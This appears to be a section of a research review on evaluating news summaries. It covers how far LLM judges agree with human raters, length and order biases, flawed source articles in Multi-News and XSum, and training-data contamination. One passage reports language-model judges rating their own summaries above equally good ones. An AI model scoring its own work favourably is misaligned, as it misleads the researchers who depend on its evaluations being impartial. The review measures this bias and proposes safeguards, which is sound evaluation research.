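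*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge with both groups of SummEval raters, who had scored the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the three experts' scores, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with the five crowdworkers'. A judge 64 times larger did not close the gap. The crowdworkers' averages were statistically reliable, so random error does not explain the difference, and the experts predicted the crowdworkers' scores no better than the judge did. A judge's reported agreement with humans therefore means little unless the report specifies who the raters were.

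Liu, Fabbri and colleagues similarly found that when people rated summaries without a reference, their ratings had almost no correlation with the number of reference facts the summaries contained. Language-model judges that had done well on SummEval predicted that number no better than traditional metrics did. This result counts against the judges only if the references contain the right facts, which is doubtful for CNN/DailyMail.

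### Long summaries and the judge's own

People who rate summaries without a reference tend to prefer long ones. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues asked raters which summaries they liked without showing them the article. The raters tended to prefer longer summaries, and their preferences strongly predicted the ratings that people gave when they could see the article. The researchers suspect that models trained on human feedback have learned to produce summaries that such raters prefer. Gigant and colleagues list a preference for length and sensitivity to the order of summaries among the known biases of language-model judges. Researchers can address the order bias by shuffling the summaries. To address the length bias, they can give every system the same word limit, or at least publish average lengths beside the scores.

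Judges may also favour their own work. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) reports that models rated their own summaries above others that people considered equally good. The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to be better or worse at recognising their own CNN/DailyMail and XSum summaries. The better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it favoured them. But not every model has this bias. In *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated its summaries compared with other judges, while Llama-3.1-70B underrated its own.

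Figures from Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues show that the effect can be large in recent models. They averaged five judges' scores with and without each model's verdict on its own summaries. Including Claude Opus 4.6's verdict cut the human references' lead over Claude on faithfulness from 0.49 to 0.26 points. To move the average that far, Claude must have scored its own summaries about 1.15 points higher than the other four judges did, on a five-point scale. The same calculation gives 0.55 points for GPT-5.4 and 1.0 for Qwen3.5.

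Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that self-preference shows mainly in coherence and conciseness, because it reversed the order of human and model only on those two qualities. But the effect was largest in faithfulness, the quality for which researchers most often want a judge. The simplest protection is to exclude a model's scores for its own output, as they did for their main results.

### When the judge reads a faulty article

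Scoring without references avoids their faults but not those of the source articles. A judge cannot detect that the scraper saved the wrong page. In the Multi-News set about Politwoops, a system that summarised the website's description of itself would get full marks for faithfulness and coverage, because the judge would be given only that description. A summary of the wrong fundraising campaign would score equally well if the wrong article were the longest in the set.

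Boilerplate should do less harm than a missing story, because Gigant and colleagues' metric gives little weight to text that recurs throughout a collection, such as an archive notice, and a capable judge will probably recognise a cookie message. Neither can restore a missing story, so anyone planning to use reference-free scoring on Multi-News has to clean the source articles first.

XSum needs a different precaution because its source articles lack their opening sentence, which serves as the reference summary. A judge that reads only the rest of the article will correctly mark guessed details as unsupported, but it may misjudge coverage if the missing sentence contained the main news. It is better to restore the sentence and give the full BBC article to both the systems and the judge. This is possible only because the sentence is no longer needed as a reference.

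### What researchers use now

Summarisation research has continued to grow since capable language models arrived. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues count 110 papers on it at the main language-processing venues in 2020 and 278 in 2025. The evaluations below show the range of current practice.

| Evaluation | Articles | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, 2025 | CNN/DailyMail, XSum, Newsroom, new BBC articles | BERTScore against model-written references, and a faithfulness detector |
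| *BLooP*, March 2026 | CNN/DailyMail, CCSum, Multi-News | ROUGE and BARTScore |
| *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, May 2026 | CNN/DailyMail | Judge with direct scoring |
| Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, June 2026 | Five other datasets, one of them news | Human raters, judges and claim checking |
| *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, July 2026 | Articles from news outlets | GPT-5.5, sentence by sentence |

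Researchers still use CNN/DailyMail, XSum and Multi-News, mostly to test methods on small open models. *BLooP*, for example, tests Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. With its method, Llama has the best ROUGE score on CNN/DailyMail and Gemma the best BARTScore, so it is still unclear which metric to believe. Researchers also still use CNN/DailyMail through SummEval, on which they test judges.

Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues' study, which tests the strongest models in the table, uses none of the three. They point out that CNN/DailyMail and XSum are probably in the training data of many language models, which may have been trained on the stored references as well as the articles. New references would solve only half of that problem, because a model can't have memorised a new summary but may still have been trained on the story. Xu and colleagues added BBC articles from 2024 for this reason. Those articles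 are now old enough to be in the training data of newer models, so a benchmark that depends on unseen news regularly needs new articles as well as new references.
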